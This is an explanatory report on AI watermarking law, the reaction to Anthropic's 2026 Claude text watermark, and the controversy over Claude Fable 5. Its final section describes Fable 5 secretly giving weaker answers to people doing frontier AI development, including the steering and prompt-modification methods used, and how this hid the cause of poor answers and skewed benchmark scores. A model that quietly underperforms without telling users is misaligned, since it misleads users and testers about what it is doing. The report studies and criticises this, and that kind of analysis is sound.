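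From January 2027, large online platforms are due to start reading provenance data and showing it to their users. Platforms will then often turn the hidden disclosure into a visible one for people who see a picture there, but this may happen long after the picture's maker could have chosen another tool.

### China's explicit and implicit labels

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They divide labels into explicit ones, which people can see or hear, and implicit ones, which are in the file's data. If content could confuse the public, an AI service must add an explicit label, such as a notice beside a chatbot's text, a spoken warning in a synthetic recording or words on a generated picture. The service may provide a copy without this label if a user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling, but it must then keep a record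 of the request for at least six months.

The implicit label goes in the file's metadata. It contains a statement that the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and a number for that piece of content. The Measures encourage digital watermarks but do not require them, so a paragraph copied out of a file can lose its implicit label. Platforms that distribute content must check the metadata for this label and add a visible notice when they find it. They also add their own name or code and content number, so the file can show where it was published as well as where it was made.

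Providers must explain their labelling methods in the user agreement and prompt users to read the requirements. This duty to inform users is clearer than any in Article 50(2) or the Californian Act. It is probably less useful in practice than it looks, because many people accept user agreements without reading them.

### What each law puts in the mark

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
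| Content that needs a hidden mark | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video | Generated files, including text files |
| Minimum information | That AI generated or altered the content | Provider, system and version, time, unique identifier, and whether AI created or altered the content | That AI generated the content, provider's name or code, and content number |
| Detector | Required; free under the Code, with restricted access allowed for text | Free public tool | None required from the AI service; platforms read the metadata |
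| Telling users about the hidden mark | Voluntary under the Code, apart from the clause on removing metadata | Only before the tool displays personal information | In the user agreement |

The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the group that drafted the Code's marking rules, who described them as "aligned" with California's Act. That is mostly right for images, since one signed C2PA record can serve both. However, California requires the provider's name, the system's name, the time and the model version, while the Code only encourages signatories to add the first three and says they "may" include the model version.

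A zero-bit watermark like SynthID-Text can meet the EU's minimum, because it only has to show that the content came from AI, but it cannot carry the unique identifier that California requires. Giving each of ten billion pictures its own number takes at least 34 bits, because 33 bits allow only about 8.6 billion numbers. The number can link to a web page with the remaining details.

A content number doesn't name anyone, but the company that issued it may be able to look up which account made the picture. Under the EU's stricter approach, the European Commission holds that marks should concern how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator to mark content. A company that uses one record worldwide will have to reconcile that advice with the identifier California requires. The simplest way is not to keep the link between numbers and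 accounts.

### When a mark can identify someone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An organisation that collects such data from someone must tell them, among other things, why it is collecting the data, who will receive it and how long it will be kept. The European Commission confirms that marks and detectors must comply with data-protection law.

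How this applies depends on the mark. A zero-bit watermark with one key for all customers identifies nobody, so the developer has nothing to notify anyone about. An account number is personal data when the developer can connect it to a customer who is a person. Separate keys for separate customers should count as personal data too, even with an empty payload, because the developer can use them to single someone out. That conclusion follows from the definition, but there is no known ruling on it.

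A developer may have to give notice of its mark even if no one else who holds the text can decode it. This would follow if the reasoning in a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which concerned the parallel rules for EU bodies, also applies to companies. The dispute was between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking agency that had passed coded comments to a consultant that could not tell who wrote them. The judges accepted that such data may not be personal for the recipient, but held that the agency's duty to inform people depended on what the agency itself could identify when it collected the comments.

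Commenting on a draft of the Code, WITNESS (2026), a human-rights group that works with video evidence, asked for explicit guidance on what counts as personal data in signed metadata, a question it called "genuinely contested." Under the final Code, signatories are to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the extra metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, but the Code does not specify which identifiers are personal.

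Even where the GDPR requires notice, it may not require a company to reveal the mark. Its list of required disclosures includes purposes and recipients, but not techniques. A privacy policy stating that the company uses account data to trace leaked text might satisfy the list without mentioning a watermark. Spain's Supreme Court gave weight to the listed requirements when it annulled La Liga's fine. But the GDPR also requires processing to be fair and transparent in general, and a regulator could argue that people cannot understand how their writing is traced unless they know it carries a tag.

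A developer also can't skip the notice simply because it would reveal the secret marking. The GDPR excuses a notice that would seriously impair the purpose of the processing only when the data came from somewhere other than the person concerned. The notice requirement matters less when the developer is trying to catch a rival company, because the GDPR protects people and not companies, though the accounts may belong to named employees.

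Article 50(2) concerns what a system produces, so a developer needs a separate justification for marks on requests, like the altered line in Claude Code. If the software reads details such as a time zone from a user's computer, the EU's ePrivacy rules may also require consent, unless reading them is strictly necessary for the service the user asked for.

### When silence misleads customers

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading omissions. A business breaks this rule if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs, and the omission is likely to lead that consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The decision can be whether to buy or keep a subscription.

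The European Commission notes that the use of AI may itself be an essential characteristic that a seller must disclose, but it does not say the same about watermarks. OpenAI's 2023 survey gives some support for treating watermarks as material, since a sizeable minority of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. The argument is weaker now that the law requires rivals to mark their text too, because a customer who knew about the mark would have fewer unmarked alternatives. It is much stronger for a hidden account number, since a whistleblower choosing a tool to polish an anonymous letter would plainly want to know about it.

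American law has no general federal duty to disclose that ordinary content came from AI, as Barnes & Thornburg points out, but the ban on deceptive practices still applies. The FTC asks whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. In a 1984 decision about International Harvester's tractors, it distinguished half-truths from complete silence. It was reluctant to call silence deceptive and judged it under the separate test of unfairness. A company that never mentions its watermark may therefore be safer legally than one that announces "no user data in your text" while giving every customer a separate key. The FTC's case against Vizio also involved a misleading description, and it ended in a settlement, so it did not establish how a court would treat silence.

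An invisible safeguard may be easier to challenge legally than a watermark. Paying customers care about the quality of the answers, and a company that advertises its best model while secretly weakening some replies has withheld information about the product's main function. The company could respond that its terms allow safety restrictions and that no customer expects an answer to every question. The outcome would probably depend on how specific the terms were and how many ordinary requests the restriction affected.

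The EU directive protects only consumers. It covers a programmer who pays for Claude Code personally, for use outside work, but a software firm that buys the same tool for its staff has to rely mainly on its contract.

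## How did users react when Anthropic announced a text watermark?

After Anthropic announced a text watermark in August 2026, thousands of people argued about it online. Dozens said they had cancelled their subscriptions, although Anthropic said cancellations had not risen overall. A common complaint was that the watermark would spoil Claude's writing or code. Tests of the published method have found no loss of quality in prose and a possible small loss in code.

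### Four days without an explanation

Anthropic first described the watermark on a support page in the week of 10 August. It promised that new models would mark their text "from day one" worldwide, and that details of how to detect the mark would follow. It did not explain how the mark worked.

In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’ Without Explaining How Claude Marks* (2026), the technology writer John Gruber called the announcement "infuriatingly opaque". Anthropic had promised that the watermark would not change the meaning, quality or readability of an answer. Gruber inferred from this that Claude must be adding invisible characters rather than choosing different words, and that anyone quoting a marked passage would paste those characters into their own prose.

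The guess was wrong. On Friday 14 August, Anthropic published a longer post, in which it identified the method as a version of SynthID-Text and stated that Claude adds no hidden characters. Anthropic compared the watermark to a game of Monopoly in which the players use the digits of pi, starting at a random place, instead of rolling a die. The game feels the same to the players, but someone who knew pi could later work out from the list of moves where they came from.

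Anthropic's fuller explanation corrected Gruber's mistake but did not win him over. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, Gruber (2026) complained that Anthropic should have ruled out hidden characters from the start, then attacked the real method at much greater length. One writer's reaction proves little about users in general, but it shows that a fuller explanation can give a critic better grounds for objecting.

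The 14 August post was about "future Claude models", and Anthropic was still working on marks for the older ones, so many of those who complained that week had probably read little or no watermarked text. They were responding to the announcement and to what they imagined the watermark would do.

### What Anthropic told users

By November 2026 Anthropic had disclosed something under each of the seven headings that apply to any mark.

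| What users can learn | What Anthropic disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| That a mark exists | Yes | Nothing |
| How it works | A version of SynthID-Text that changes only the source of randomness | The exact setting, its strength, and any cutoff for predictable words |
| What it carries | Nothing about the user, the organisation or the chat, in the mark or its key | How many keys there are and who holds them |
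| Which outputs bear it | Text from a list of models, in every product and country | How much text, especially code, goes unmarked in practice |
| Who can read it | Anthropic and organisations that it approves | How often the detector is wrong |
| Whether they can decline it | They cannot | Whether users outside the EU will ever have a choice |
| When notice comes | On a support page, then in a news post | Anything beside the marked text itself |

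Because the statement about what the mark carries includes the key, it also amounts to a denial that each customer has a separate one.

Anthropic was less clear about the method. If the watermark changes only the source of randomness, Claude must be using SynthID-Text's non-distortionary setting, which leaves the probability of each word unchanged. But the same post's discussion of code mentions the watermark's "nudge", which sounds more like a green list. Anthropic could settle the question by naming the setting. Nemecek and colleagues point out that this would not reveal anything about the key or make the watermark easier to remove.

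### Why the watermark applies outside Europe

Users in other countries asked why a European law should affect their writing. Anthropic answered that it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region" and would keep looking for one.

The machine-learning writer Raschka was puzzled by this, because software adds the watermark while the model is generating text. Anthropic would not have to train a separate model for Europe and could in principle turn the watermark on only for European users. A reader then pointed Raschka to Article 2 of the AI Act, under which the law can apply to a provider outside the EU if people use its system's output inside the EU. A consultant in Atlanta may ask Claude for a report and send it to a client in Munich, so an account's location doesn't reliably show where the text will end up.

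That makes marking everything the cautious choice for Anthropic, but not all other companies have felt obliged to do the same. Gruber noted in August that no other provider had announced plans to watermark text outside the EU, and he found it hard to believe that a company reportedly seeking a $2 trillion valuation could not confine the mark to one region. OpenAI's decision two months later to begin with EU users partly supports his argument. A company can limit the mark to one region if it accepts that some unmarked text will reach Europe.

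Critics also objected that Anthropic was marking more kinds of text than the law required. James Padolsey, a developer whom Gruber quotes, argued that marking everything "discards distinctions the law expressly attempted to preserve". That is fair, since the law exempts translation, grammar correction and source code. But those distinctions are hard to apply to a request such as "fix the grammar and make it flow better", which is only partly exempt.

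### How many people cancelled

No one outside Anthropic knows how many customers left because of the watermark. Ubergizmo's *Claude AI Faces Wave Of Cancellations Over New Invisible Watermark Feature* (2026) described the wave as "noticeable". Business Insider gave a much more modest count, finding that "dozens of people" had posted on X about cancelling, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Criticized For Adding Watermarks to Text that Claude Generates*. 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, adds that Business Insider interviewed four of them and that some provided confirmation that they had cancelled.

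If 100 people gave up the cheapest Claude Max plan, at $100 a month, Anthropic would lose $120,000 a year. The company had 300,000 business customers in September 2025, so a loss of that size would barely affect its revenue. Posts on X are a poor measure of cancellations because they miss people who cancel without posting and include people who say they have cancelled but haven't.

Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no increase in cancellations since the announcement. It had an obvious interest in saying so shortly before selling shares to the public, and a few days is too short to show cancellations by businesses with annual contracts. Still, the statement is consistent with the other evidence. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* suggests that the cancellations might be "a blip", since people often announce on X that they are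 leaving an AI company. Some people posting that week also blamed a newspaper article about the business past of the chief executive's wife. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* found no evidence of a material loss of customers.

A tool that its developer said could remove the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars on the programming site GitHub within a week. Nobody had published evidence that it worked, and giving a star takes one click, so the stars are a sign of how much attention removing the watermark was getting, but weak evidence of what people did.

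### What the people who left were afraid of

The customers quoted in Business Insider's report mainly worried that other people would find out they had used Claude. A freelance developer in the Czech Republic, who used it for code reviews and translations, feared that a mark on delivered code could lead to contract penalties. An AI consultant in Georgia wrote documents for businesses and had Claude edit them. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, thought the mark could cause trouble in universities and workplaces with strict rules on AI, even when the underlying text was original. Villarroya was moving to other companies' tools, including Grok.

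Some of their fears were better founded than others. Light corrections leave hardly any mark, but the support page had warned that a mark could remain after Claude proofread, translated or summarised a text, and the consultant took this to mean that any edit would mark the whole document. Several Slashdot readers corrected a commenter who believed that fixing a single typo would mark thousands of words. Another reader suggested asking the model for a list of corrections and making them by hand, which keeps the model's wording out of the document.

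The developer and Villarroya were right, however, to expect a mark on translations. In *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, Bergmann (2026) rejects the popular comparison with a "scarlet letter" and describes the watermark as a way to infer whether, or how much, Claude was involved. This is reassuring only if teachers and clients interpret a positive result as carefully.

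Some users had a less sympathetic reason to leave. Gizmodo notes that a few admitted they did not want clients or teachers to detect AI in work they expected a person to do. Their cancellations suggest that the watermark deterred people from passing off AI work as their own, as many people want it to. Cancellation counts don't distinguish these customers from those who felt that Anthropic had treated them badly.

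Many people online also feared that the company itself would trace them. Nemecek and colleagues list this as one of four recurring claims, along with claims that the mark lowers quality, that anyone can remove it, and that nobody can escape it. They drew these claims from widely read discussions and warn that they did not survey how common each one was. They also describe the last two as contradictory. That is true if the claims are taken literally, but Padolsey gave a consistent version, in which a determined cheat can remove the mark by rewriting the text, while an honest person who asks Claude for a translation will never think to do so.

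The word "watermark" also caused confusion. One Slashdot reader complained that Claude had been "incorrectly watermarking" projects by naming itself as their co-author, in some cases months before the announcement. That credit is a visible label that anyone can read and delete, and it is unrelated to the announced watermark, which is a pattern in Claude's word choices.

### Gruber's objection to hidden purposes

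Gruber's main argument was that a watermark must make text worse, since it sometimes favours a word other than the one the model ranks highest. No two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, he argued, so "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" differ in meaning. He thought a writing tool should choose the best word it can within the limits of speed and cost, because those limits serve the user, while a watermark serves somebody else.

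This last step is correct for some watermarks but not for the kind that Anthropic describes. Suppose Claude is finishing the sentence "My favourite tropical fruits are mango and", and gives "pineapple" a probability of 45%, "bananas" 35% and "papaya" 20%. Without a watermark, the software picks at random according to these probabilities, so it writes "bananas" about one time in three, even though "pineapple" is likelier. If a green list with a bonus of δ = 2 favoured only "bananas", that chance would rise to about 80%, which is the distortion Gruber had in mind. Under the non-distortionary setting, the chance stays at 35%, the same as without a watermark, when averaged over all the values that the key can produce.

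Gruber's mistake was partly excusable. Google wrote in the public description he quotes that SynthID "adjusts these probability scores", and Anthropic had not said which setting it used.

404 Media quotes the journalism scholar Jeff Jarvis accusing Anthropic of treating language as random. But Claude already chose its words partly at random before the watermark was added. Developers could have the model always pick the most likely word, but that tends to make its prose repetitive, so they generally prefer to let it vary. Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing* makes a related point in reply to Gruber, which is that the watermark acts while the model is choosing its words, so there is never a finished piece of writing for it to corrupt.

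Neither reply addresses the complaint about purpose. Gruber wrote that a secret key "calls every single word choice into question", because a reader can't tell whether "bananas" was chosen for the sentence or for the detector. The technology writer Siegler was troubled that Claude marks even private answers that nobody intends to copy elsewhere, and wrote of the change: "Even if you don't notice? Especially if you don't notice." A user can accept the quality measurements and still resent a tool that works partly for someone else. On the other hand, some readers would like to know whether a machine wrote the text they are reading.

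Other writers cared more about being unable to opt out. In Rands in Repose's *No way to opt out*, Michael Lopp, who had subscribed to Claude Max since it began, called the announcement "tone-deaf" and planned to look for another writing tool. He did not object to a watermark on code, since he did not claim to have written the code himself. An option to turn off the watermark for prose would therefore have satisfied Lopp but not the Czech developer, who was worried about watermarks on code.

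### Does the watermark make prose worse?

Nemecek and colleagues could not compare Claude with and without its watermark, because only Anthropic can switch it off. Instead, they tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text, in its non-distortionary setting, on two smaller models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times. The first answer had no watermark. The second had a watermark but used the same random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws. The third had no watermark and used a different seed. Two ordinary answers to the same question always differ somewhat, so comparing the first and third answers shows how much difference to expect without a watermark. Before the experiment, the researchers set the largest change they would count as equivalent.

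They first measured perplexity, or how surprising a text is to another language model. The watermark lowered it by 0.3% on both models, well within the 5% limit. Rerunning the models with a different seed made no difference on Gemma but raised perplexity by 1.5% on Llama, a larger change than the watermark caused. They then had a language model compare the answers in pairs without telling it which were marked, and it rated most pairs as ties. Counting both wins and ties, the watermarked answers scored 50.1% on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama, where 50% means no preference. The watermarked answers were also as similar in meaning to the unmarked ones as two unmarked answers were to each other.

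This is good evidence that the published method does little harm to ordinary English answers. It is weaker evidence on the point that mattered to Gruber, because the judge was a model, and a professional writer might notice things that a model doesn't detect. Claude is also far more capable than either model in the experiment.

Google had compared user ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses with and without a watermark. With the watermark, the rate of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01% higher and the rate of thumbs-down ratings 0.02% lower, differences small enough to be chance. This test would have revealed a watermark that regularly produced awkward or useless answers. Thumbs ratings are a crude measure, though, and Gruber calls the test worthless because nobody gives an answer a thumbs-down for choosing bananas over pineapple. In a smaller Google study, people compared marked and unmarked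 answers side by side and saw no difference in quality.

None of these tests could show the method's known cost, a loss of variety when someone asks the same question repeatedly.

### Does it make code worse?

For code, Nemecek and colleagues had the two models attempt each of 364 programming problems ten times in all three conditions. They ran every program against the tests that came with its problem.

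| | Passed with watermark | Passed without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.8% | 61.4% | +0.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 63.8% | −3.1 points |

Gemma's result is consistent with the watermark having no effect. On Llama, about 31 more programs in every 1,000 failed with the watermark, and changing the seed produced no similar increase. The margin of error excluded zero and extended slightly past the five-point loss the researchers had set as their limit, so by their own standard they did not show that marked and unmarked code were equivalent on Llama.

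Nemecek and colleagues conclude that the public's worry about quality was largely out of proportion. That seems right for prose but a little too confident for code, since a programmer who lost three working programs in every hundred would have reason to complain.

The loss is hard to explain, because the non-distortionary setting should leave the success rate unchanged when averaged over many keys. The particular key may have happened to favour a bad choice after some common piece of code, so that the model made the same choice whenever that code came up. Another key might then do no harm, or even help slightly. Finding out would require a test of Claude with Anthropic's own key.

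Watermarks that alter probabilities have a clearer effect. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports that models wrote fewer working programs when such a watermark was applied to every token. Skipping predictable tokens prevented most of this loss. Anthropic says Claude's watermark also skips words where only one continuation would work.

The same experiment should somewhat reassure people who were afraid of being caught. Given one marked and one unmarked program, the detector would have scored the marked one higher only 55% of the time on Gemma and 57% on Llama, compared with 50% by chance. Between a quarter and a third of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. The Czech developer's clients would have learned very little by running this kind of detector on a short program, although long comments or documentation might have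 given them more evidence.

The detector missed many marked texts, even in prose. With the threshold set to flag one unmarked text in 100, it caught 39% of marked passages of 200 tokens and 56% to 59% of those of 400 tokens. It averaged the scores for each word, and Anthropic may well have a better detector. But if Claude's detector performs similarly, a teacher who checks short answers will miss most of the marked ones and learn little from a negative result.

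### Refusals and truthfulness

A watermark could change what a model is willing to do even if the prose still looked fine. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested green lists and Aaronson's scheme on four models trained to be safe and helpful. Some watermarked models became more helpful but less safe, while others became so cautious that they were less useful. Watermarking also affected truthfulness.

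A watermark could change whether a model refuses a request, because the first word of an answer often decides this. Suppose a model responds to a dangerous request with "Sorry" 70% of the time and "Sure" 30% of the time. If a green list with δ = 2 includes "Sure" but not "Sorry", the chance of a refusal falls to about 24%. Aaronson's scheme keeps the average chance at 70%, but with a fixed key it gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, so if the model complies with a request once, it will comply again.

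The study did not cover SynthID-Text, and Claude's watermark may not change how often Claude refuses requests. Anthropic has reported internal tests of content, creativity and readability, and Google's ratings measured general satisfaction. A change in refusals would affect only a small share of conversations, so it could easily go undetected in all of these. Anthropic could check by sending Claude the same dangerous and harmless requests with the watermark on and off, then publish how often it refused.

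### Who can use the detector

Gruber objected that Anthropic can check a text for the watermark but "you" can't. In August Anthropic expected to offer a detection service soon, and 凤凰网 reported that it would be free and open to users and third parties. By 10 November, according to Anthropic, the service was in a private preview. Regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil-society groups could apply to use it. So could businesses that must check their own Claude output to comply with the law.

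Ordinary subscribers are not on that list. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, confirms that most people still could not test a text on 20 November. A school can therefore run a student's essay through the detector, but the student cannot test it first or repeat the test after an accusation. Anthropic plans to widen access.

By then the watermark had also spread to older models. The list of 10 November includes at least 14 models with marked text, including Claude Opus 4.7. A customer who had stayed with an older model in August to avoid the watermark would probably have been getting marked text by the autumn.

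### Why Google and OpenAI are poor comparisons

Google had announced a watermark of the same family in May 2024, and Nemecek and colleagues note that it drew far less public attention. The commentary that did appear raised different concerns from those of Claude's users, many of whom thought two years later that their watermark was too intrusive. When Google published its method in October 2024, *AI watermarking must be watertight to be effective* discussed plagiarism and mass-produced misinformation, and its title reflects a worry that a watermark might be too weak.

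Any of several differences could explain why Google's announcement in 2024 had a quieter reception than Anthropic's in 2026, and not all of them concern how well each company handled it. Google described its method from the beginning, while Anthropic left people guessing for four days. Google's closed detector also gave users less to fear, and its announcement covered only the Gemini app and website, while Anthropic's covered programming tools and business customers too. People may also have cared more about AI writing in 2026 than in 2024, when fewer of them depended on it for their jobs.

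OpenAI took a third approach in October 2026, when it introduced text watermarks for EU users first, left them off by default for API customers, and restricted access to its detector. In August, Gruber had urged OpenAI to promise never to watermark text unless the user asked. OpenAI did not go that far, but it gave its API customers a choice that Anthropic's did not have.

Even if OpenAI's users complained less, the reason could be that they had a choice, that fewer people were affected, or that Anthropic had already made text watermarks familiar. European customers who wanted to leave ChatGPT in protest also had fewer unmarked services to switch to than those who left Claude in August.

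All three companies announced their watermarks, so comparing them can show at most how users respond to different announcements. To measure the effect of disclosure itself, a researcher would have to compare two similar groups that received the same marked text, where only one group knew about the mark. Anthropic told everyone at once, which was fairer to its customers but left no uninformed group to study.

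## What happened when hidden measures in Claude came to light?

In the summer of 2026, before Anthropic announced its text watermark in August, users learned of two hidden measures in its products. In June, its new model Claude Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker help to people developing large AI models, without telling them when it did so. At the end of that month, independent developers found that Claude Code had since the spring been marking some of the requests it sent to Anthropic. Fable 5's invisible safeguard changed the answers themselves, and Claude Code's marker was in the requests, so neither was a watermark on Claude's output. Anthropic apologised for the safeguard and made it visible, and said it was removing the marker. The Chinese technology company Alibaba banned Claude Code, but nobody measured how much trust Anthropic lost among its other users.

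### How Fable 5 weakened its answers

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June as the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. The two models share weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but Fable 5 has additional classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests for risky subjects. If a classifier detected a question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice about the switch.

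Anthropic treated "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models, differently. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage from the system card, the document in which Anthropic reports a model's safety tests. The passage gave as examples building the pipelines that feed text to a model in the first stage of training, building the systems that spread training across many computers, and designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but safeguards would make the answers less useful without notifying the user. Anthropic named three methods for doing this.

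Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. For example, if a user asked how to divide a training run among 1,000 chips, the software could add an instruction to keep the answer general.

A steering vector changes the model's internal calculations. At each stage of its work, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. The software adds a second list, v, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

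h′ = h + αv

Developers can find a suitable v by recording the model's numbers for two kinds of text, such as skilled and clumsy code, and taking the average difference.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of extra weights. A common version leaves a large table of weights, W, as it is and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

W′ = W + BA

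If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain only 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. A developer can keep such an addition ready and switch it on only for flagged requests.

Anthropic did not say which method it used for which requests, and its phrase "methods such as" meant there could be others. It estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much higher within an affected organisation. If these organisations used Claude as much as the average organisation, the safeguards would have affected at least 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3). Companies that build language models probably use Claude more than average, so the share was probably lower.

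The visible safeguards triggered much more often. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback to Opus 4.8, so fewer than 5% did. A session can contain many requests, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large.

### One paragraph in 319 pages

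The safeguard was only partly covert. On the day of release, Anthropic disclosed the safeguard's existence, purpose, methods and estimated reach. But it did not disclose what the classifier counted as frontier development, and users could not tell whether a particular answer was affected. The policy was also in a 319-page document that few customers would have read before asking their first question.

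According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, criticism began within hours of the release. Anthropic had written the policy down, so nobody had to test the model or take software apart to discover it. If Anthropic had said nothing, users might not have noticed for a long time, since a deliberately weakened answer can look like an ordinary mistake.

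### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic had separate reasons for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. It wrote in the system card that it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker protections. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a classifier could also stop people who ignored the terms. After the backlash, a spokesperson also cited national security. For example, Anthropic did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their AI chips, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

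*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement from Anthropic's developer account on X explaining the secrecy. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release the model sooner, with few mistaken interventions.

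In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi explains why a hidden safeguard can catch fewer harmless requests than a visible one. Every visible switch to Opus 4.8 shows users that the classifier has caught a request, so someone with bad intentions can learn its limits by trial and error. To compensate, the developer has to make the classifier broader, which means it catches more harmless requests. A hidden safeguard doesn't give users this feedback, so it can stay narrow.

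The narrow hidden safeguard helped honest users as well as Anthropic, because a researcher working close to the forbidden subjects was less likely to trigger it than a broad visible one. But anyone who did trigger it by mistake was worse off, because they didn't know to rephrase the question, complain or use another model.

### What the critics objected to

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic had chosen the opposite of the safe path, because it would advance the frontier and increase its own lead by continuing to use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, feared that the policy would hold back medical research that depends on AI. Making the safeguard visible would not have answered either objection.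 Neyshabur's fear was broader than the stated policy, which covered the infrastructure for training language models and not, for instance, a small model that looks for tumours in scans. But a classifier could have confused the two.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models and writes Interconnects, objected mainly to the secrecy. Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to restrict biology and cybersecurity openly, but asked why it had not treated AI research the same way. Lambert wrote that a model that became less intelligent "without notifying me" was "categorically misaligned AI". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. The backlash extended beyond Anthropic's regular opponents to people who usually agreed with it on safety, including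 Ball.

The secrecy also affected people whose requests never triggered the safeguard. Suppose Fable 5 makes serious mistakes in 5% of difficult requests even without the safeguard, and the safeguard spoils every answer it touches. If 0.03% of requests trigger it, it causes only about one in 170 bad answers. At a company where it affects 30% of requests, it causes about 90% of them. Most users therefore had little reason to suspect sabotage when they got a poor answer, but the secrecy kept them from distinguishing themselves from the few who had very good reason to suspect it, and kept those few from knowing it too.

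For this reason thezvi thought a visible safeguard would do less harm even if it triggered ten times as often. Weakening 0.03% of requests is a small intrusion, but the disruption is much larger if people worry about 3% of them. The 3% is a guess, but in the replies on X, thezvi found many people confidently asserting that the true rate must be much higher than Anthropic had said.

Nobody outside Anthropic could check the 0.03% figure. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov points out that it measures how often the safeguard triggers, not how often it triggers on the wrong person. If one request in 10,000 really concerned frontier development and the classifier caught all of them, two-thirds of the requests it flagged would be mistakes. Anthropic said there were very few false positives, but only Anthropic knew what the classifier was meant to catch and which requests it had caught.

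Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* observes that the safeguard worked against an aim in Anthropic's constitution, the published statement of how Claude should behave. The constitution asks Claude to be open about any way in which it is failing to help, and Anthropic changed neither the constitution nor the training based on it. More generally, a developer could use the same technique to make a model less honest or less impartial for one group of users, and could quickly withdraw it. Forethought does not accuse Anthropic of doing so. Whether Anthropic's safeguard was dishonest is a separate question, as is how an outsider could verify that a model is unaltered.

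### What hidden changes do to a test score

Independent testers need to know which system they are measuring. If Fable 5 had secretly weakened its answers during a test of AI engineering, the testers would have recorded a lower score without being able to tell whether the model lacked the skill or the safeguard had suppressed it. They also could not have identified the affected questions to repeat them.

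The newsletter article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the visible safeguards caused trouble for testers as well. About 8% of the tasks in one set of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis fell back to Opus 4.8. Another tester, Vals AI, therefore published two kinds of score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% if Opus 4.8 could answer the refused questions and 55.56% if every refusal counted as a failure. Readers can see why the scores differ so much and choose the one that matches how they would use the model, whereas a hidden safeguard would have left them with a single unexplained score.

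Visible safeguards still caused problems for testers. Claude Code recorded a switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search for it and sort the results. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept its private questions for 30 days, which was an unrelated problem. The hidden safeguard covered a much narrower subject than the visible ones, so it would probably have distorted fewer tests, but testers could not have corrected for it.

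### The reversal

On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic told journalists that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson told Fortune that "we made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised for not getting the balance right. From that week, Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests, and the user would see a notice every time. Quiroz-Gutierrez's report describes the earlier version as silently switching to a less capable model, but according to the original passage there was no switch, and Fable 5 itself gave the weakened answers.

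The restriction remained. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusal. Anthropic also warned that a visible safeguard would flag more harmless requests while it improved the classifiers, so users would know when they were interrupted but would be interrupted more often. The speed of the change suggests that the visible system was already close to ready, since Anthropic was using it for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic therefore seems to have hidden the safeguard more to limit false positives than out of technical necessity.

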